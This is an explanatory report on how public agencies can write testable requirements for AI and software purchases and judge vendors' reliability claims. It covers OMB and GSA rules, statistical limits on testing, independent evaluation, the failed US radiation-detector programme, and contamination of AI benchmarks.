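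Several vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports. This is closer to what a manager wants to know, but it too means little unless the vendor says whose reports it timed and how long they took before.

Vendors gave the researchers two main reasons for saying so little. They expected anything they wrote to a government to become public under records laws and reach their competitors, and one vendor described its methods as "our edge". Many build on other companies' models and cannot find out how those models were trained. Kuehnert and colleagues add that vendors treat the completed forms as advertisements because the coalition publishes them in a searchable registry. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete.

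These reasons better explain why vendors don't describe their training data than why they don't report results. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can't describe that firm's data, but it can test its own chatbot on a city's questions and report the score, which would reveal little about its methods. Some vendors may not have run such a test, and others may have disliked the results. The forms don't show which explanation applies, because the researchers assessed what vendors wrote and did not test the products.

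The sample could overstate or understate what vendors would tell a buyer. These vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they may be more open than most, but they were writing for publication and might tell a buyer more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to open a conversation. They advise local governments not to base technical evaluation on them, and suggest independent audits, trials and testing instead.

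### Staff skills and purchases nobody reviews

The agency then has to write the requirement itself, and many agencies are short of staff who can do it. Of the seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied, five had no capacity to develop AI, so they depended on outside products and had few staff who could question a vendor's figures. The sample leaned towards large cities that the researchers reached through professional contacts. Small towns and water districts probably have even less expertise.

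An agency without AI specialists can still write a testable requirement. One city finance specialist, speaking to Kuehnert and colleagues, didn't care how a product was programmed and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" An official with that attitude is well placed to specify a function, a set of operating conditions and a baseline for comparison. The risk is that the vendor will later answer with a percentage and nobody at the agency will ask what it is a percentage of.

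Purchases that bypass review are harder to fix. The cities in the study bought AI under general purchasing rules, which set the level of scrutiny largely by price. Even a well-written requirement in a city's tender documents would never apply to a tool cheap enough to escape review. Price is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a tool needs, because a free chatbot that a control-room operator consults during an emergency could do more harm than an expensive one that drafts newsletters.

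### What federal rules require

The federal government decides how closely to examine AI based on its use rather than its price. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the testing, impact assessments and waivers from the Biden administration's guidance, so the core of these rules has continued under a new president.

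M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI in certain uses is high-impact. They include the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, traffic control systems and the medical functions of medical devices. A human who makes the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the category. Before an agency puts high-impact AI into service, it must:

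- test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- write an impact assessment that sets out the expected benefit compared with existing agency processes;
- have someone in the agency who took no part in the development review that assessment;
- obtain a signature from the official who accepts the risk.

The agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

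Of the five parts, OMB asks for a function, a baseline and something close to operating conditions. It sets no threshold and lets agencies support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an agency could satisfy the rule with a paragraph explaining that controllers found a tool helpful.

An AI use can avoid the strict rules in three ways. An official can document that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practical.

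The definition may be the widest of these gaps, because much depends on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. OMB's list includes AI for screening job applicants, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of applicants unlikely to need the extra scrutiny. People could make a similar argument about a planning tool such as the FAA's SMART by saying that it only informs them.

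### Rules for the purchase itself

M-25-22 governs contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and extensions of older contracts after that date. It directs agencies to seek demonstrations that closely reflect the real operating environment and, "to the greatest extent practicable", to test the products on offer before choosing one. Every AI contract must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly afterwards. OMB requires the agency to define the test data for those evaluations, make them as similar as possible to the data the system handles in service, and keep them hidden from the vendor.

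The last condition guards against test contamination, in which a model scores better than it should because it was exposed to the test material beforehand. OMB's M-25-21 makes contamination harder to prevent because it allows an agency without access to a vendor's model to give the vendor its evaluation data and receive the results. The agency then can't rely on that dataset for later tests, because it can no longer be sure that the next version of the model wasn't trained on it. OMB also allows agencies to send questions to the system and record the answers, which exposes less because the vendor never receives the correct answers. The vendor may still keep the questions unless the contract forbids it.

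The memorandum also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor with spelling suggestions, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own work. Neither memorandum binds cities, states or private power companies, so the water utility could copy the terms but could not cite them as law.

### What changed in 2026

OMB does not appear to have replaced either memorandum in 2026. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added to them, giving agencies until 11 March 2026 to require contract terms on unbiased output from large language models.

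GSA adopted a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated assessments of a vendor's language model, including for truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model less truthful, less safe or worse at its tasks. GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its existing regulations and has yet to complete formal rulemaking.

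*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's user agreements. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature. Much of the AI that runs inside infrastructure contains no language model, so the clause would not protect its buyers. One example is a pump detector that learns from vibration readings.

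### Rights to secure before signing

The contract is the agency's best chance to get the rights it needs to test a claim. Federal rules give agencies some of these rights and leave others to negotiation.

| Right | What federal rules provide | What the agency still has to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete independent evaluations | Access before the award, including to paid versions |
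| Use of its own data | Agencies test on data hidden from the vendor, and vendors may not train commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | A ban on keeping test questions, and a right to the system's raw outputs |
| Notice of model changes | OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new AI features; GSA requires reports of harmful changes to language models | Notice before any change, time to repeat the test, and a way back to the old version |
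| Publication of results | Contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing test methods and results internally | Permission to publish results outside government |

Notice matters because a test result applies only to the version tested. GSA's seven-day rule covers only changes that make things worse, and the vendor decides whether a change has done so. The notice may also arrive after staff have relied on the new model for several days. OMB encourages agencies to require that each new version meet the performance standard before it goes into service, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. A utility would then need to rerun the original test for each new version, so it should keep the test data and method ready.

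In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post aimed at private buyers, Zava (2026) praises GSA's clause for combining notice of a model change, access to the successor model, and tests that the buyer runs. He would copy that structure but warns other buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A single water district certainly lacks that power, and might do better by joining neighbouring districts in one purchase.

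The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, which has no legal force, tells plant operators to demand that vendors be open about how they have built AI into their equipment. The guidance also warns about drift and unexplained decisions, so it makes sense to ask any vendor how staff will notice that the model has become less accurate and what evidence they will see with each alarm.

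The right to publish test results is the one agencies are most likely to forget and vendors have the most reason to resist. If one utility publishes its results, the next can compare its own with them. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had no such figures. The agency can release the measure, the conditions and the scores but keep the test data secret so that it can reuse the data. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they most feared exposing their methods. Publishing the results this way would not do that, though it would reveal a poor score.

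### Do detailed requirements shut out better products?

Detailed requirements can also do harm. An agency writes them from what it knows, which usually means the products already on the market, and by the end of a slow purchase they may describe outdated tools. A vendor with a better method then has to disguise it, strip it down or not bid. OMB warns that traditional statements of work may contain "unnecessary or overly-limiting requirements".

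In the pump example, if the utility had asked for software that reads vibration sensors and labels each pump daily, it would have excluded a rival product that measures the motor's electric current and estimates how many days remain before the pump fails. That product might give earlier warnings and need no sensors on the pumps.

The usual reply is that an agency can specify the outcome and leave the method open. Apart from listing the sensors already on site, the utility's requirement mentions neither vibration nor labels. The maker of the current-based product could bid and would be judged by the same two counts. OMB recommends this approach, called performance-based acquisition, in which the agency states its objectives and vendors propose how to meet them.

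The reply holds for methods, but a required outcome can also dictate a design. The FAA's limit of three seconds of downtime a year didn't specify a technology, yet it pushed IBM into a very complicated one. An agency can reduce this risk by asking what each increase in the threshold is worth, as the utility did with its visits and breakdowns, and by inviting bidders to price a lower threshold as well. It should also be willing to revise the threshold when the evidence changes, but much slower to change the measure, because earlier results can't be compared with results from a new one.

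Some conditions on method have to stay. The utility may reasonably insist that the software can't stop a pump by itself, however well it predicts faults. Other conditions concern where a product comes from, and these can exclude a product even if it does well in tests. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI under a draft of GSA's clause. According to Will, the final version doesn't require contractors to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose developers publish everything including the training data. Models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, did not get this exception. There may be good security reasons for the distinction.

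Little evidence shows that outcome-based requirements expose overstated AI claims. OMB recommends them without citing cases. The best support comes from purchases that lacked them and had problems, such as the Defense Department's Project Maven.

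## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Once an agency has a testable requirement, it must decide how much evidence would show that a system meets it. Testers can often check an ordinary failure rate within months. Checking a limit on very rare failures would take longer than the system's service life, yet some contracts, including the FAA's with IBM, have set such limits.

### The rule of three

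Suppose a system has run for some time without failing. To find out what that proves, call *p* the chance that it fails on any one trial, where a trial might be one request or one day of service. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier an unbroken run must be. Statisticians usually stop believing in luck when its chance falls below 5%, so the highest believable *p* is the one that satisfies

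(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. For a system that runs continuously, *T* hours without a failure give an upper limit of 3/*T* failures per hour.

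The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation with no complications so far is safe. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists the rule's assumptions: independent trials, two possible outcomes, and a constant probability of failure. For the probability to stay constant in practice, the system must not change and the test conditions must match operating conditions.

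IBM's en-route workstations once ran for 49 hours in an informal test. Even if nothing failed in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/49 per hour, or about one failure every 16 hours. Showing a rate below one failure in ten million hours takes about 30 million failure-free hours. That is about 3,400 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 100 copies running at once.

Testing for three times the required interval between failures is also the bare minimum, because a system that fails even once doesn't pass. A system ten times as reliable as required would still fail such a test about a quarter of the time. The FAA's *Reliability, Maintainability, and Availability (RMA) Handbook* (2008) therefore suggests testing for about ten times the required interval, which allows four failures. For a system that should run 30,000 hours between failures, that means running one copy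 for more than 30 years or 30 copies for a year. The FAA considered neither option realistic in a major purchase.

The upper limit is a worst case, and an agency that treats it as the expected failure rate can be too cautious. If the water utility assumed a new tool would fail at that rate, it could reject a good one. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such cautious figures may backfire when people use them in later calculations, and they advise using everything already known about the risk to reach a candid estimate.

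In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that if nothing is known about a system except that it has run for some period without failure, it has a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without failure. By their formula, a system that had run for only 49 hours without failure would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a year without one.

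### Availability in seconds

Availability is the share of time a system is working. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so a system that works 99.99999% of the time is down for about 3 seconds a year.

| Requirement | Downtime a year | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's original limit for the Advanced Automation System | 3 seconds | 99.99999% |
| The limit after 1994 | 5 minutes | 99.99905% |
| The older equipment | 2 hours | 99.977% |

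The FAA's 2008 handbook assigns 99.999% to critical services, which is almost the same as the 1994 limit.

An availability percentage combines how often a system fails with how long it takes to recover. Suppose a contractor says that its system will fail only once in 20 million hours and needs two hours to recover, which gives an availability of 99.99999%. Testers can measure the recovery time by making the system fail on purpose, but they can't measure the 20 million hours between failures. The FAA used this example to explain why it no longer wanted availability as a contract term. It recommended separate limits on the time between failures and the time to recover, which testers can check more easily.

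The same availability percentage can also describe very different services. According to the FAA, a one-hour outage every year and a 15-second outage every couple of days give roughly the same availability. The FAA thought controllers could cope with the short outages but that the long one might endanger traffic. Littlewood and Strigini, also discussing air traffic control, thought rare long outages were probably less dangerous than frequent short ones. An agency has to decide with its own operators which pattern is more dangerous before it signs a contract, because the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

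### One real alarm in a thousand

The pump detector produced one result per pump per day. Systems that produce results more often can raise far more false alarms. Suppose a power utility's sensors send a million readings a day, and ten of them show a real fault. The vendor's software correctly classifies 99% of faults and 99% of normal readings. On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones (1% of the 999,990 normal readings), so about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm took a minute to check, the utility would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts just to check them.

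The utility should have asked what share of alarms would be real (the precision) at its own fault rate. The vendor can't calculate this without that rate, so the utility has to supply it. If the utility wants half of its alarms to be real, the software can wrongly flag only about one normal reading in 100,000. Catching all ten faults instead of 9.9 would make almost no difference to the workload.

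Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* found the same problem in software that watches computer networks for attackers. Under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate was the factor that limited its usefulness. Vendors may instead quote the area under a ROC curve, which plots the share of faults caught against the share of normal cases wrongly flagged. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that this figure can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. The power utility's software would look close to perfect by this measure.

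False alarms are also much easier to test for than missed faults, because normal readings are plentiful. The power utility collects 300,000 of them in about seven hours, enough by the rule of three to check a limit of one false alarm in 100,000. Readings from one morning are hardly independent, though, so the utility should spread the sample over months. To show that the software misses no more than 1% of faults, testers need about 300 faults, and the software must catch them all. The power utility would wait a month for that many, but the water utility, which has 20 serious faults a year, would wait 15 years.

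The utility actually needs to know of 80% of serious faults in time, which is feasible to test. Learning of 14 faults in a row in time would support the claim that the software meets this requirement. Learning of 16 out of 20 in time would match the threshold exactly, but the long-run share could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. To narrow that range, the utility could pool its results with those of its neighbours or run the software on old recordings that the vendor has never seen.

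### Failures too rare to test for

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, explains why testing cannot demonstrate the most extreme reliability figures. It classes a system as ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. A typical aviation requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

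One way around this might be to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed for each program to reach its target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving rare ones that take longer and longer to find. By the 40th failure of one command-and-control system, the team had spent 22 times as long on testing as the software could then run, on average, between failures. By the 130th failure the ratio was 70. A study of large IBM systems found many faults that would each cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini put their share at about a third, while Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025),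 in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, put it at over 60%. On either figure, programmers can fix many faults and hardly improve reliability.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than in real life. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for their extreme target. A program that draws up a daily pumping schedule might qualify. Butler and Finelli expected the gain to be smaller in practice, because systems that act rarely usually need more computing per input and someone must decide whether each answer was right. Checking one schedule could take an engineer an hour.

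### Evidence from outside the test

A reliability estimate based on a system's design, rather than its test record, can change greatly with a single assumption. Engineers may, for example, have added a spare computer that takes over when the first one fails. The FAA's handbook gives the example of a pair of servers that each fail once in 30,000 hours and take half an hour to repair. If the switch to the spare always works, the pair should fail once in a billion hours. If the switch works 99% of the time, the figure drops to 1.5 million hours, and at 95% it drops to 300,000. Nobody can estimate the switch's success rate accurately enough in advance, so the billion-hour figure is close to a guess.

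Redundant components also add complexity. *Design for Validation* describes an experimental F-16 fighter whose developers ran three computer channels out of step, partly as protection against lightning. This greatly complicated the system, and design oversights in combining its parts caused most of the anomalies that testers found in flight. A buyer also cannot assume that two programs written by separate teams will fail independently. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, such pairs were more reliable than single programs, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently, because some inputs are hard for every team.

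A developer's record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a company has met an extreme target in eight projects out of eight, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will meet it too. That is a good reason to prefer the company, but it is too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software.

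Long service with many copies is much stronger evidence. American telephone switches reportedly kept to a limit of 3 minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But an agency that buys an early version has no such record. Kalra and Paddock examined this problem for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. They asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need 275 million miles without a death, a figure that follows from the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence before release. Fleets that carry paying passengers now cover distance much faster, but only after release.

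In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly. Many developers of self-driving cars simulate dangerous scenarios instead of ordinary miles. Zhao and colleagues point out that passing many scenarios gives no failure rate unless testers also know how often each one occurs on the road.

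Formal proof, in which engineers show mathematically that a program matches its specification, needs no trials. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no practical problem for which proof gave near-complete assurance. That judgment is out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. But as they also pointed out, a proof applies to a written description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Machine-learning systems also lack a complete specification, though engineers can still prove narrower properties, for example that the software never sends a command to a pump.

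Together, these kinds of evidence justify more confidence than testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini thought the improvement would be modest, leaving reliability claims several orders of magnitude short of the most extreme requirements. However, they never proposed a fixed limit, and in 2011 they objected to people who attributed one to them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

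### When the conditions or the model change

All these calculations assume that conditions in service will resemble those in the test. Suppose a forecasting tool for a power grid has run for 3,000 ordinary days, at one site or several, without a serious error. By the rule of three, its error rate is at most one day in 1,000. But if 2% of days in service bring severe storms, the test included no such days, and the tool fails on half of them, the true rate is one day in 100. That is ten times the supposed upper limit, and the errors fall on the days when operators most need the forecast. The grid operator should therefore test the tool on storm days separately and report that result on its own. Sixty storm days without an error would show only that the tool fails on no more than about 5% of such days.

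Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends Kalra and Paddock's reasoning but stresses that it assumes an unchanged system used in an unchanged way. Strictly, evidence from one version therefore doesn't count for the next. If a vendor replaces its model every month, a single installation runs each version for about 720 hours. Even with no failures, that supports no better claim than one failure in 240 hours. With 100 installations, the limit would be one failure in 24,000 hours.

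An update can make a system less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards shows that it did none. Salako and Muhammad review some statistical methods for carrying evidence over from the old version, but the assessor has to justify the assumptions behind them, such as that the change was an improvement. This is easier for a small correction to ordinary code than for a retrained model, whose behaviour may change on inputs that nobody meant to affect.

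A vendor can also make its reliability figure look better by leaving out failures it has fixed. The FAA's handbook acknowledges that such a figure could be infinite for a system that fails every day, as long as the contractor promptly fixes each cause. The agency treated the number as a measure of how quickly the contractor responds. The FAA advised fielding a new system only when it had proved more stable than the one it would replace, because pass/fail reliability tests had become impractical.

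### Statistical work on machine learning

In recent research, Salako and Muhammad study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In their hypothetical example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. Many logs would record only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that an assessor who makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An agency should therefore require logs that record false alarms and misses separately, along with the software version and the operating conditions.

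Even a detailed log leaves some verdicts uncertain. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or braked for no reason. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account for mistakes in that reconstruction. The water utility has a similar problem when a fitter replaces a part after an alarm, since nobody will learn whether the pump would have stopped. Its rule that the fitter must find damage of an agreed type reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

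Researchers are also adapting these methods to chatbots, as in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). For chatbots, testers must also estimate which questions people will ask and how often.

### Testing what is testable and limiting the rest

An agency can use the rule of three to sort claims before it pays for a test. The figures below assume no failures, 95% confidence and representative conditions.

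| Claim | Evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The water utility knows of at least 80% of serious faults in time | 14 faults | About 8 months |
| The same, for at least 99% | 300 faults | 15 years, or less with pooled data |
| At most one false alarm in 100,000 readings | 300,000 independent readings | Weeks or months |
| At most one software failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
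| At most one software failure in ten million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |

No agency can test the last claim before it buys, so it should make sure the system will be safe even if the claim is false. British nuclear regulators took this approach in guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993. Plant designers could not assume that software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it was, so any further safety had to come from separate equipment.

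A fallback can replace an untestable requirement with two testable ones. Suppose software fails at most once in 1,000 hours, and staff or a simpler system fail to take over at most once in 100 attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they occur together at most once in 100,000 hours. Testers can check the first figure with 3,000 failure-free hours and the second with 300 successful drills. To support the same claim for the software alone, they would need 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years. The fallback reduces testing by less if one storm can disable both it and the software, so some of the drills should take place in bad conditions.

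The FAA gives similar advice for its own systems. Its handbook says the chance of reaching the necessary availability with any single safety-critical system is unacceptably low, and calls for two independent systems from the start. The agency admitted that in many cases it had bought the backup only after the main system fell short.

A fallback also works only if someone notices the failure, and operators may not notice a forecast that is wrong but plausible. Where they could not catch such an error in time, the agency has to limit what the software may do. If the pump detector can advise but cannot stop a pump, and the fitters keep up their monthly inspections, its mistakes can at worst cause some wasted visits and miss breakdowns the utility would have had anyway. If the utility cancels the inspections to pay for the software, it will depend on a detection rate that would take 15 years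 to confirm.

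## What makes a test independent

A test is independent when the people who design, run and report it take no direction from the vendor or the programme office, and neither pays them based on the result. The programme office is included because officials who have committed a budget to a system may want a good score as much as the vendor does.

Jabatan Digital Negara's *Definition of IV&V*, a page from Malaysia's digital government agency, sets out the usual standard for organisations that check software. They should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer:

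- Technical independence means that the testers did not build the system and work out for themselves how it might fail, using their own methods and data.
- Managerial independence means that the testers decide what to test, when to test it and what to report.
- Financial independence means that the testers' money comes from a budget the developer cannot cut, and does not depend on the result.

A test can have technical, managerial or financial independence without having the other two. Suppose a water utility hires a consultancy to test a vendor's pump detector. If the consultancy relies on the vendor's own recordings, it lacks technical independence. If the vendor can delay or edit the report, the consultancy lacks managerial independence. If the vendor pays for the test and might offer the consultancy more work, it lacks financial independence.

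Outsiders also find faults that honest insiders miss. NASA writes in its software handbook that independent reviewers found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA is describing the value of its own service, but it also accepts the cost of independent checking, which its *SWE-141* makes compulsory for its top category of projects.

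### Five kinds of evidence

Vendors may describe almost any outside involvement as independent testing. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Kind of evidence | Who usually pays | Who sets the test | Who publishes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | The function exists |
| Public benchmark | Researchers write it; the vendor pays to run it | Researchers, in full view of vendors | Often the vendor, which can choose the scores it reports | A rough comparison between products |
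| Vendor-paid audit | Vendor | Auditor and vendor, by negotiation | Whoever the contract names | Facts that the vendor keeps from the public |
| Government test centre | Taxpayers | The centre | The centre, where agreements allow | Performance of rival products under identical conditions |
| Operational test by real users | Buyer | The users' organisation or a separate test office | Buyer | Performance in service, with ordinary staff |

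An operational test has the most realistic conditions, but it isn't independent if the programme office runs it and writes the report. A test at a government centre is more independent but less realistic. The United States used both kinds of test on a set of radiation detectors, and the first big government test went badly wrong.

### The radiation detectors

Trucks and shipping containers entering the United States pass between large radiation monitors. The older monitors detect radiation but can't identify its source, so granite and kitty litter set them off. US Customs and Border Protection officers then have to inspect the cargo again with a handheld device that can identify the source.

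In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office began a programme to buy the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, a monitor that would do both jobs. The office expected to spend $2 billion to $3 billion. Each new monitor would cost about $377,000, compared with $55,000 for an old one.

The office justified the purchase by assuming that the new monitors would correctly identify highly enriched uranium, a material for nuclear weapons, 95% of the time. It already had results from 2005 tests in Nevada, which NIST had analysed. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, GAO's March 2007 testimony, compared this assumption with those results.

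| Case | Uranium correctly identified |
|---|---|
| The office's assumption | 95% |
| Uranium alone, 2005 test, the three winning companies | 70–88% |
| Uranium masked by harmless radioactive material, best winner | 53% |
| The same, second winner | 45% |
| The same, third winner | 17% |

Officials told GAO that the 95% figure came from the performance specification, but GAO did not find it there. The officials also said the monitors would improve, without explaining how or when. In this case the buyer overstated the capability.

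The baseline was no better, because the office took its figures for the old monitors from a 2004 trial that used no highly enriched uranium and whose monitors had one detection panel instead of the usual four. It also priced an old monitor at $131,000, more than double the contract price. In July 2006 the department awarded contracts worth up to $1.2 billion to Raytheon, Thermo and Canberra. Congress then barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness".

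To support that certificate, the office held a formal test in Nevada in February and March 2007. The test was rigorous in some ways, since the old and new equipment scanned the same cargo and NIST worked out how many runs the statistics required. But the office first held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals", in which the contractors recorded the radiation from the test materials and adjusted their software to identify those materials. The formal test then used almost all the same materials, mostly in the same combinations.

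GAO described this in further testimony that September, also called *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007). Rehearsals are sensible, because testing a machine with a loose cable would waste scarce nuclear material. The office's mistake was to reuse the rehearsal materials in the scored test.

Other choices also favored the new monitors. Scientists at the national laboratories had warned in November 2006 that the masking materials were too weak, and that cargo passing through foreign ports often gave off much more radiation. The office replied that it could not get stronger materials before its certification deadline of 26 June 2007. The office also left out a step that customs officers take with the handheld devices, sending unclear readings to specialists, so the existing method was not tested at its best.

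The office had also run 12 "blind" combinations of materials, which it said neither its testers nor the vendors knew in advance. GAO pointed out that the vendors used some of the same nuclear materials to calibrate their monitors every day, and that the office had not asked NIST how many runs it needed. GAO judged the whole exercise a "developmental demonstration" and recommended that a group in the department with no part in the purchase run any further tests. A year later, GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) found that the office's report on a further phase of the 2007 tests did not fully disclose the limits of the results.

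For the next round, in 2008, the office barred contractors from helping carry out the performance tests, and GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) called the results more credible. The results were also less impressive: the new monitors detected uranium better than the old ones behind light shielding of about the thickness assumed in official guidance, but their advantage shrank when the shielding was slightly thinner or thicker.

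Customs officers then tried the monitors at real border crossings and seaports. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) covers three attempts:

- In early 2009 the new monitors sent more trucks for a second inspection than the old ones did, and Customs suspended the test after about two weeks.
- In July and August 2009, with revised software, they sent about 70% fewer, against a requirement of 80%. Most of the remaining alarms falsely indicated nuclear-weapon material. One monitor also shut down without alerting anybody, and only the old monitor working beside it kept cargo from passing unscreened.
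- In late 2010, when the office wanted the monitors only for second inspections, they failed 6 of 10 criteria. Some would not start in the morning or run for a whole day, and false alarms held up traffic.

The department told Congress in October 2011 that it was cancelling the programme. Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011) put the spending at roughly $230 million over five years, around a tenth of the planned cost. The FAA had lost more than six times as much on the Advanced Automation System. Congress's condition probably explains much of the difference, because it stopped the department from moving to full production based on the 2007 scores.

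Some of the reasoning behind the cancellation was weak. Officials said the monitors needed trucks to pass at an average of 2 miles per hour during second inspections, which they thought impossible at ports. They could not show GAO any analysis to support this, and state weigh stations manage to keep trucks at that speed. The failed criteria and the false alarms are better reasons for cancelling, and they came from the agency whose officers would have had to use the machines.

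### Contaminated benchmarks

The detector test was a case of test contamination, which also affects AI benchmarks, usually without anyone arranging a rehearsal. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, where the questions and answers of many public benchmarks also appear.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for contamination in a benchmark of real programming faults from 12 open-source projects. Normally a model reads a project's code and a description of the fault, then writes a correction. They gave models only the description and asked which file needed changing. The best result was 76%, against 53% on faults from projects outside the benchmark. When they asked models to reproduce code, matches with the original text reached 35% on the benchmark and 18% elsewhere.

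| Step | Radiation detectors, 2007 | Programming benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Contractors recorded the test materials in rehearsals | Faults and their corrections were on public websites |
| Adjustment | Contractors changed their software to identify those materials | Training changed the model to predict that text |
| Formal test | Almost all the same materials | The same published faults |
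| Sign of the problem | GAO compared the rehearsal list with the test list | Models named the right file without seeing the code |
| Remedy | Keep contractors out and use new material | Write new tasks and keep them secret |

The 76% doesn't prove that models had memorised the corrections. The projects are well known, and a model that has learned how they are organised might guess the right file, as an experienced programmer would. Similarly, a detector is supposed to recognise uranium, so recognising it doesn't prove memorisation. In both cases, testers need to know whether the skill carries over to combinations the system hasn't encountered.

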